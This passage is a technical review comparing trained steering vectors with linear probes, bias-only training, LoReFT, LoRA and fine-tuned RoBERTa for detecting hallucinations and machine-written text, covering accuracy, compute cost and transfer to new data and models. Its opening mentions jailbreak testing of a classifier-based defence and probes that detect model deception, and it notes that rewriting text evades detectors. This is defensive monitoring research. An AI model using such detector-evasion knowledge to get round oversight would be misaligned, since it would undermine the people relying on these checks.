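Linear probes now form part of larger defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines them with separate classifiers to block harmful requests. It reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That result doesn't measure the probes alone. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes detected deception across several datasets.

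In the Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues also tested a simple way to change the final representation without training a vector. They appended a passage asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of that passage. This probe did about as well as the one with the moving average. The appended question leads the model to gather the relevant information at a known position, much as TSV's vector is supposed to do at the last token of an answer.

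Park and colleagues' self-evaluation baseline included a suitable question for detecting hallucinations, but they used only the probability of one reply. Training a linear probe on the full hidden state at the end of that question would test whether a learned vector helps detection more than a plainly worded question does.

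## Is it better than fine-tuning the model's weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on labelled examples. Separator vectors have done about as well in the published comparisons, although fine-tuning can alter a model in many more ways than one added vector can. TSV scored 0.6 to 3.8 AUROC points higher than LoRA, a popular light form of fine-tuning, while training about 800 times fewer numbers. S2D mostly beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller and older model than S2D's observer. Neither study fine-tuned all the weights of its own observer model, which would be the most direct test.

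### A steering vector is a bias term

The last step of a feed-forward block multiplies the block's internal activations $a_t$ by a weight matrix $W$. In many models it also adds a constant vector $b$, called a bias. The result then joins the residual stream. If $\tilde h_t$ is the stream just before this, the layer's output is

$$h_t = \tilde h_t + W a_t + b$$

and steering at that point gives

$$h_t + \lambda v = \tilde h_t + W a_t + (b + \lambda v)$$

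Adding a fixed vector after a layer is the same as changing that layer's bias from $b$ to $b + \lambda v$. Llama and Qwen models have no bias at this point, which is equivalent to a bias fixed at zero, so a separator vector adds a bias to one layer. Training the vector is therefore a very small kind of fine-tuning, and only the rest of the model is frozen.

Training biases alone is an older idea. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, replaced every bias $b$ in BERT, an early transformer, with a trained $b + \Delta b$, and left all the weight matrices alone. They also trained a linear classifier on top. These are their average scores for the smaller BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

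| Trained part, besides the classifier | Share of the model's weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 82.3 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Biases inside the feed-forward blocks | 0.03% | 80.0 |
| Biases of the attention queries | 0.01% | 76.6 |
| Nothing | 0% | 62.1 |

The last row is a linear probe on the final layer. Adding trained constants inside the network raised the probe's score by 20 points, which is encouraging for separator vectors, although a probe on a better layer might have closed part of the gap. But BitFit trains biases in every layer. Even the query biases are about 9,200 numbers across 12 layers, and training only those lowered the score by nearly six points compared with training all the biases.

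Bias training compared best with full fine-tuning when there was little training data. On RTE, a GLUE task with 2,500 training examples, it scored 72.3 and full fine-tuning scored 70.5. On QQP, which has 364,000, it scored 84.0 and full fine-tuning scored 87.1. Ben-Zaken and colleagues also saw full fine-tuning overtake bias training as they trained on larger subsets of one question-answering dataset. TSV uses 32 or 64 labelled answers and S2D about 1,000 texts, so both have little enough data that a bias should lose least to methods that train more of the model.

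### What LoReFT and LoRA can do that a constant cannot

LoReFT, a method from *ReFT* (2024), also edits hidden states in a frozen model, but its edit depends on the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top (W h + b - R h)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. LoReFT replaces the coordinates of $h$ along these directions with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$. When $W = R$, LoReFT adds the constant vector $R^\top b$ to $h$, so it can reproduce any steering vector at the same layer.

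LoReFT can also do more than a constant shift. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding (−9, 0) separated (10, 1) from (10, −1) because both had the same large first coordinate. Suppose another text of the first class has the hidden state (4, 1). The same shift moves it to (−5, 1), 124 degrees away from the first text of its class, which is now at (1, 1). LoReFT can set the first coordinate to 1 for every text, with $R = (1, 0)$, $W = 0$ and $b = 1$, which moves both texts to (1, 1). It can also widen the gap between the class averages at the layer where it is applied, which adding a constant can't do.

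LoRA changes the model's weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$ but is built from far fewer trained numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input $x$, LoRA adds $\frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$ to the matrix's output, so the change varies with $x$. LoRA usually acts in many layers, so it can alter how the model combines tokens throughout the model.

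### TSV against LoRA and LoReFT

Park and colleagues trained LoRA and LoReFT in their own framework, with the same few labelled answers plus unlabelled ones. This makes the comparison better controlled than the one with SAPLMA, which had different labels and a different readout. The last two columns give AUROC in percent:

| Model | Method | Trained numbers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
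| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 3.4 million | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| | LoReFT | 32,000 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| | TSV | 4,000 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA | 2.5 million | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| | LoReFT | 28,000 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| | TSV | 3,600 | 87.3 | 79.8 |

TSV came first in all four tests, but only its lead over LoRA on TriviaQA with Qwen is reasonable evidence that it did better. On TruthfulQA it led LoRA by 0.6 and 1.4 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points if the detectors' errors are independent. TriviaQA has a larger test set, and TSV's leads there were 2.0 points with Llama and 3.8 with Qwen, or about 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors.

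The results against LoReFT are more mixed. TSV's 8.0-point lead on TriviaQA with Llama is over six standard errors, but its leads on TruthfulQA are only about one and a half standard errors, and the two methods nearly tied on TriviaQA with Qwen. These standard errors also don't include variation between training runs. Park and colleagues report that TSV's scores varied by at most 0.9 points over three random seeds in these tests, but they give no such figure for LoRA or LoReFT.

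LoReFT can reproduce any TSV, so its lower scores can't come from a lack of flexibility. Either it overfitted, because it has eight times as many parameters as a TSV to fit to a few dozen labels, or its training settings didn't suit the task. Overfitting alone doesn't explain the scores well, because LoRA has about 100 times as many parameters as LoReFT and beat it in three of the four tests.

The comparison may favor TSV, because Park and colleagues tuned its layer and nine other settings but report only one configuration for each rival. They used LoReFT with rank 4 and applied it to every token at the layer that had worked best for TSV. The rank is a normal choice, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls rank-4 LoReFT a competitive baseline on a steering benchmark. But *ReFT* recommends tuning which layers and token positions to edit, and in that paper's tests on commonsense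 questions, LoReFT beat LoRA.

LoRA had rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0005. It probably changed only the attention blocks, because its 3.4 million parameters are exactly what rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers would require, and the Qwen count fits the same pattern. *ReFT* cites earlier work in which LoRA did less well when restricted to attention. With a search over ranks, layers and learning rates, LoRA might therefore have matched or beaten TSV.

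The experiment establishes that one constant vector can compete with a method that trains hundreds of times more parameters, at least when labels are scarce. It also weakens the case that steering is special, because LoRA improved the prototype rule almost as much as TSV did. With nothing else trained, that rule scored about 52% on TruthfulQA.

### S2D against a fine-tuned RoBERTa

Liang and Li compared S2D with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights that researchers often fine-tune as a text classifier. On the older DetectRL texts, both caught more than 98% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate when the training and test texts came from the same generator. When the generators differed, S2D caught 96% on average and RoBERTa caught 69%. RoBERTa did worst when it was trained on Claude Instant's texts and tested on ChatGPT's. It caught 14% of them, while S2D caught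 nearly all. OpAI-Bench is a more current comparison because newer models revised its documents.

Liang and Li trained both detectors on 512 pairs from one generator and tested them on 302 documents, once for each of the four generators. Each cell shows the percentage of machine-revised texts that RoBERTa and then S2D caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Training texts from | Tested on Gemini-2.5-Flash | Tested on GPT-5.4 | Tested on GPT-5.4-nano | Tested on Qwen3-8B |
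|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 / 100 | 36.1 / 60.5 | 38.8 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 / 92.1 | 70.3 / 81.0 | 69.6 / 68.3 | 63.0 / 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.4 / 99.5 | 61.3 / 70.3 | 95.0 / 96.2 | 84.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0 / 100 | 36.5 / 56.8 | 64.3 / 82.5 | 94.4 / 91.4 |

They also report AUROC and the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, for 48 results in all. S2D won 39 of these and tied two. RoBERTa won the other seven:

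| Training texts from | Test texts from | Measure | RoBERTa | S2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 97.80 | 97.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | AUROC | 98.76 | 97.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | AUROC | 99.67 | 99.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 99.42 | 99.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Caught at 1% | 69.62 | 68.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Caught at 1% | 94.38 | 91.36 |
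| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Caught at 0.1% | 44.93 | 38.35 |

Most of these margins are small. The largest, 6.6 points at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, is the least reliable. The test set has 302 human documents, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.33%, and the figure for 0.1% relies on interpolation.

When the generator was the same in training and testing, S2D caught an average of 92% of the texts at the 1% rate and RoBERTa caught 90%. When the generator was different, S2D averaged 81% and RoBERTa 67%. The second gap is large, but the detectors differ in more than their training method. S2D's observer has about 23 times as many weights as RoBERTa and was trained on far more text. RoBERTa also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may have missed the ends of longer documents.

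The linear probes from the previous section help separate these causes. S2D's averages in this comparison match its earlier results on fully edited texts, so the two experiments probably used the same documents. Logistic regression on the unsteered observer's activations detected 89% of the texts from familiar generators and 79% from new ones. If the experiments are comparable, 12 points of S2D's 14-point lead over RoBERTa on new generators come from using Llama's activations, and at most two from steering. Applying LoRA to the same Llama model would be a more informative test of fine-tuning.

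### What training costs

Training very few numbers saves less computation than one might expect, because the error signal must still travel back through every layer above the vector to determine how the vector should change. For TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, TSV adds the vector at layer 9, so the signal must pass back through 23 of the model's 32 layers.

Sending the signal back through a layer takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer forwards, and working out changes to its weights takes about as much again. A training step on one text therefore takes roughly as much computation as 1.7 forward passes for TSV, 2 for LoRA in all layers and 3 for full fine-tuning. Training a probe takes only one forward pass per text in total, because the activations can be stored and reused. The same pass can save activations from every layer, so trying the probe at another layer takes almost no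 extra computation, while trying a separator vector at another layer requires another training run.

Memory shows the same pattern. Full fine-tuning with an Adam-type optimiser usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for an eight-billion-weight model, which is more than one 80 GB GPU holds. A frozen copy takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, plus room for activations. The trained numbers and their optimiser data add about 66 kilobytes for TSV and 54 megabytes for LoRA. Both are tiny next to 16 GB, so LoRA needs almost the same hardware as TSV despite training about 800 times as many numbers.

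Park and colleagues estimate that training and testing TSV took about 0.1 GPU-hours with each of the two smaller models, 0.2 with Qwen-2.5-14B and 1 with Llama-3.1-70B. In a timed comparison on TruthfulQA, TSV was faster than LoRA, LoReFT and SAPLMA, and slightly slower than HaloScope. The SAPLMA result is odd, because a small classifier on stored activations should train very quickly. It probably reflects the particular implementation.

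### What running the detector costs

Liang and Li measured four detectors on one A100 GPU, processing one text at a time:

| Detector | Training time | Peak memory in training | Time per text | Peak memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | none | none | 0.50 s | 58 GB |
| L2D | 1,213 s | 45 GB | 2.03 s | 43 GB |
| RepreGuard | 836 s | 42 GB | 0.32 s | 38 GB |
| S2D | 759 s | 40 GB | 0.30 s | 39 GB |

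Binoculars needs more memory because it loads two models. The L2D times exclude rewriting the texts, which took about 300 GPU-hours across all experiments. S2D used 39 GB, which suggests that the observer ran at four bytes per weight. If so, the usual two-byte format would save about 16 GB.

The table has no row for RoBERTa. RoBERTa has a twenty-third of the observer's weights, so it should need only about 4% of the arithmetic per text. A fine-tuned small model would therefore be much cheaper to run than S2D for a university that screens many essays, even though S2D trains only 4,096 numbers in its steering vector.

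Hallucination detection has a different baseline, because the model has already computed its unsteered activations while writing the answer. A linear probe can classify the answer with one weighted sum of those activations. TSV can't, because adding its vector at one layer changes every token's hidden states from that layer upwards. The model has to process the question and answer again from that layer, or from the beginning if the hidden states there weren't saved. Adding the vector during generation would avoid the second pass, but it could change the answer.

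The second pass is still fairly quick, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of producing them one by one. Semantic entropy and the other sampling methods in Park and colleagues' tests generated ten further answers to each question, which takes far more computation.

The difference between vectors and probes grows with the number of things to detect. Suppose a company wants $K$ separate detectors on a model with $L$ layers, each with its own vector at layer $\ell$. They can share the computation up to that layer but not above it, so the cost in forward passes is

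$$\frac{\ell}{L} + K\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

With five detectors at layer 9 of 32, this comes to 3.9 passes. Five probes can share one pass, and they need none if the activations are already available. If a probe reads a middle layer, the pass can also stop at that layer. For an essay of unknown origin, a probe at layer 11 would need about a third of the computation S2D needs.

### What leaving the weights alone buys

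At two bytes per number, fully fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight observer adds a second 16 GB model for each task. A separator vector adds only 8 kilobytes, so one copy of the model can write answers and also serve any number of detectors. Ben-Zaken and colleagues made the same point about biases, and added that chips could have the shared weights permanently built in, with only the biases adjustable.

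LoRA and LoReFT offer most of this too. A LoRA update of the size in the TSV study takes up about 7 megabytes, and an engineer can keep it separate from the model and switch it on only for detection. If the engineer merges it into the weights instead, it adds no work to a forward pass, but the model's output changes slightly. A vector has a small advantage when several detectors run at once, because a GPU can process copies of a text in parallel with a different vector added to each, while unmerged LoRA updates need extra matrix multiplications throughout the network.

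Any detector that runs in a separate pass also leaves the generated text unchanged, so a company that has already tested its model's answers for quality and safety doesn't have to repeat those tests when it adds or retrains the detector. This is true of a steering vector, an unmerged LoRA update and even a fully fine-tuned copy, as long as the copy never replaces the model that generates the answers.

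## Does it still work on new data and with other models?

In most tests so far, the training and test texts came from the same source. In practice, people ask new kinds of question, students switch to new writing tools, and companies replace their models. TSV lost about four points of AUROC when Park and colleagues moved it between two question-answering datasets. S2D detected 83% to 100% of texts from generators not used in training, but only 61% of short texts from other benchmarks. S2D did badly even on text from generators used in training with four of the nine observer models that Liang and Li tried.

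### TSV on another question-answering dataset

Park and colleagues trained TSV on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others, using Llama-3.1-8B. In the example they highlight, a vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% for a vector trained on TriviaQA itself. The test set had 2,490 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

The transferred vector still did fairly well. It beat perplexity (76.3%), roughly matched SelfCheckGPT (80.2%), and came within a point of a vector trained on 64 labelled TriviaQA answers without pseudo-labels (80.8%). The new questions may not explain all of the 4.2-point drop, because the TruthfulQA vector was trained on half as many labelled answers and presumably acted at layer 9, whereas layer 4 worked best on TriviaQA.

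This result makes it less likely that the detector only recognises the subject matter of popular myths. That shortcut could work well on TruthfulQA, but it would help little in a trivia quiz.

All four datasets consist of short factual questions with no supporting documents, and all were used with the same prompt and BLEURT labelling. If a detector had learned to recognise phrasing that BLEURT favours, that shortcut would also work on the other datasets. The experiment therefore tests a change of topic and question style, but not a change in answer length, prompt or the definition of a hallucination.

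### Other hallucination detectors on new tasks

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested larger changes and got much worse results. They tested SAPLMA, several classifiers trained on unsteered activations (including linear probes), and ReDeEP, which scores a response by how much the model attends to the supplied documents and how much its feed-forward layers alter the prediction. They did not test TSV.

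Their main dataset was RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. It has three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from data in JSON, a structured text format. Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 95% of its business descriptions, 40% of its answers and 31% of its summaries. These rates suggested a naive baseline that uses only the task, labelling every business description a hallucination and every other response faithful.

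With Llama-2-13B, the baseline had an AUROC of 80.86%, compared with 80.29% for SAPLMA. It also narrowly beat SAPLMA with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The arithmetic is simple for a detector that gives only two different scores. If ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the three tasks were equally common, the hallucination rates above would make 57% of the hallucinated responses and 4% of the faithful ones business descriptions. That gives an AUROC of 77%, close to the measured figure.

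A trained detector could easily learn the same rule, because the hidden states clearly distinguish the JSON prompts from the others. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-2-7B identified the JSON prompts perfectly.

This also affects the earlier result from *TPA*, where TSV had an AUROC of 79.7% on RAGTruth with Mistral-7B. The naive baseline scores 72.7% on that model's responses. If the *TPA* experiment pooled the three tasks, much of TSV's apparent success may have come from recognising the task.

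Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. They also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and vice versa. Most results were close to chance. With Llama-2-7B, a linear probe scored 68.6% on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD, but 51.4% when trained on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored 55.2% when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD. Training and testing on similar tasks didn't help much, since a probe trained on SQuAD scored 50.6% on RAGTruth's question-answering task.

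The linear probes may fail less badly than their figures suggest. In most of the results, a probe's AUROC equals its recall to within rounding, as expected if both were computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, with recall averaged over the two classes. If a probe's scores all rose on new data so that it flagged every response, an AUROC computed this way would be exactly 50%, even if the probe still ranked the hallucinated responses above the faithful ones. A new threshold would fix such a probe.

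This doesn't explain SAPLMA's poor transfer. Its AUROC differed from 50% even where it flagged every response, so the AUROC must have been calculated from its scores rather than from its yes/no flags. Across tasks, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 46% and 65%. But it was no more than 60% on any single task SAPLMA was trained on, so SAPLMA had little ability that could transfer.

These results don't contradict TSV's 79.8%. RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in both their prompts and the source of their labels, since Llama-3-70B judged the SQuAD answers. Dubanowska and colleagues also acknowledge that detectors might transfer better under a narrower definition of hallucination, such as the untruthful answers in TruthfulQA. The most useful next experiment would be to train TSV on TruthfulQA and test it on each RAGTruth task separately.

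### S2D on text from new generators

Liang and Li trained S2D on text from each DetectRL generator and tested it on the other three. The table shows the percentage of machine texts it caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Training texts from | Tested on ChatGPT | Tested on Llama-2-70B | Tested on PaLM 2 | Tested on Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | over 99.9 | 91.9 | 83.0 |
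| Llama-2-70B | 100 | – | 95.4 | 91.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 100 | 100 | – | 94.5 |
| Claude Instant | over 99.9 | 100 | 92.6 | – |

S2D detected nearly all the ChatGPT and Llama-2 texts, whatever it was trained on. Texts from PaLM 2 and Claude Instant were harder to detect. Training S2D on Claude Instant texts greatly increased the detection rate for that generator, to above 99.9%.

Even the lowest figure, 83.0%, is well above the 69.2% that the best training-free detector caught on Claude Instant. On PaLM 2, though, S2D trained on ChatGPT's text did about as well as the training-free Binoculars (91.4%). In four of the twelve pairs, another trained detector caught two to five percentage points more than S2D (L2D in one pair, ImBD in three). But L2D and ImBD were less consistent, and caught only 40% and 25% when trained on ChatGPT's text and tested on Claude Instant's.

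In the comparison with RoBERTa, S2D's average detection rate fell from 92% to 81% when the generator changed to the newer models in OpAI-Bench.

S2D's performance also depends on the generator's settings. Liang and Li tested S2D on 64-token passages from Qwen2.5-7B that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. S2D had not been trained on watermarked text. Its AUROC was 96.7% at a temperature of 0.3 and 90.5% at 0.7; a higher temperature makes the model pick less probable words more often. Rewriting a machine-written text, for instance by having another model polish it, sharply lowers the detection rate of S2D and its competitors.

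### New kinds of document and longer texts

In the DetectRL tests, the human texts came from the same four sources in training and testing, so only the machine side changed. A test of text length changed both sides. Liang and Li trained S2D on 512 pairs from DetectRL with Llama-3-8B as the observer, then tested it on 400 pairs at each length from three other benchmarks:

| Tokens | AUROC (%) | Caught at a 1% false positive rate (%) |
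|---|---|---|
| 256 | 91.1 | 61 |
| 512 | 96.7 | 79 |
| 1,024 | 99.4 | 96 |
| 2,048 | 99.98 | 99 |
| 4,096 | 99.99 | 99 |

The first row may be the most important. After similar training with Llama-3.1-8B, S2D caught about 98% of DetectRL texts, which average 267 tokens. It caught 61% of the texts from the other benchmarks, which were nearly the same length. Most of this drop must come from the change of documents and generators, because Llama-3-8B was also a strong observer on DetectRL.

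Most of the loss then disappeared as the texts got longer. In each layer, S2D averages over 64 tokens in the shortest texts and 1,024 in the longest. If the tokens varied independently, averaging 16 times as many would cut the random variation to a quarter. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real reduction is smaller, but later tokens also draw on more preceding text. If the longer texts came from different documents, some of the improvement could be due to the kind of document rather than the length.

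Liang and Li ran this test partly to check whether adding the same vector to thousands of tokens would distort the representation, and they found no sign that it did. Part of the reason is that attention gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens it can draw on, with weights that sum to one. A component that all those tokens share therefore contributes the same amount whether there are ten tokens or 4,000.

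The detection rates in both tables are based on a threshold that suits the new human texts, so they don't show how well S2D would work with an old threshold. Liang and Li prove bounds on both error rates when the texts change, but both rates can still rise within those bounds. A university can correct the false positive rate by recalibrating on new human texts, but the vector may still detect less than before.

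### Changing the observer model

S2D can use any open model as its observer, but some work far better than others. Liang and Li compared nine on the same DetectRL texts. These are averages over the four generators, in percent:

| Observer | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 99.96 | 99.4 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 99.96 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.9 | 98.3 |
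| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 82.4 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 79.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 68.5 | 30.5 |

The ranking isn't explained by model size or age. OPT-2.7B, from 2022, did far better than Gemma-2-9B, which is newer and more than three times as large. Instruction tuning made little difference to Falcon. Scores also varied widely around the averages. For example, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 96.3% on ChatGPT's texts and 54.1% on PaLM 2's.

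Liang and Li's explanation is that steering amplifies differences that the observer already represents. If human and machine texts are too entangled in its hidden states, a single vector can't separate them. They advise choosing the observer on a small validation set, and checking first how much the two classes overlap without steering. A user would check this by running the texts through each candidate model, estimating the prototypes, and comparing the two classes' scores.

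The explanation is plausible, but the observer comparison doesn't establish it. The reported unsteered overlaps are all for Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't show that the weak observers started with more overlap than the strong ones.

The weak results could also come from unsuitable training settings. Liang and Li used layer 11 and the same learning rate and number of training passes for every observer. Layer 11 is about a third of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Layer depth can't explain Mistral-7B's failure, because it has 32 layers, as Llama does, but a mismatch of scale might. With a fixed learning rate, the vector can grow to about the same size in every model, but hidden states differ in size, so a shift that suits one model could be too large for another or too small to have much effect. Park and colleagues measured final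 embeddings with a length of about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Training a linear probe on the unsteered activations of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B would help decide between these explanations. If the probe separated the texts well, the activations contained the information and S2D's training had failed to use it. The probe would also complement the overlap check, which measures overlap only along the line between the prototypes. S2D trains quickly enough for a user to try several observers. The validation texts should come from more than one generator, because a model like Gemma-2-9B-Instruct might look suitable when tested on only one.

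### Why a vector can't move between models

A vector trained in one model is generally useless in another. Often it has the wrong number of coordinates. For example, hidden states have 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Mistral-7B also has 4,096, so a Llama vector can be added to its hidden states, but the coordinates of the two models don't correspond.

A thought experiment shows why equal length isn't enough. Take a model that uses RMSNorm and rotate all its hidden states by the same matrix $R$. Then adjust its weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads a hidden state and applies it again to whatever it adds. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number, and its fixed scaling of each coordinate can be moved into the adjusted weights. The new model gives exactly the same output as the original for every text. But its hidden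 states and the vector it needs are now

$$h' = R\,h, \qquad v' = R\,v$$

A random rotation $R$ in 4,096 dimensions leaves $Rv$ almost at right angles to $v$, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Adding the original $v$ to the rotated model would therefore be much like adding a random vector. Models that different companies train separately differ by far more than a rotation.

Fine-tuned versions of one model may be an exception, because they start from the same weights and may keep roughly the same coordinates. Neither study tested whether a vector learned on a base model also works on its instruction-tuned version.

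A new observer also needs new prototypes and a new threshold, since both depend on its representations. With S2D, a user can reuse the same labelled texts, or avoid the work by keeping the old observer when new generators appear. Replacing the model takes more work with TSV, because the same model writes and reads the answers. A new model makes different mistakes, so someone has to collect its answers and label a few dozen of them before retraining.
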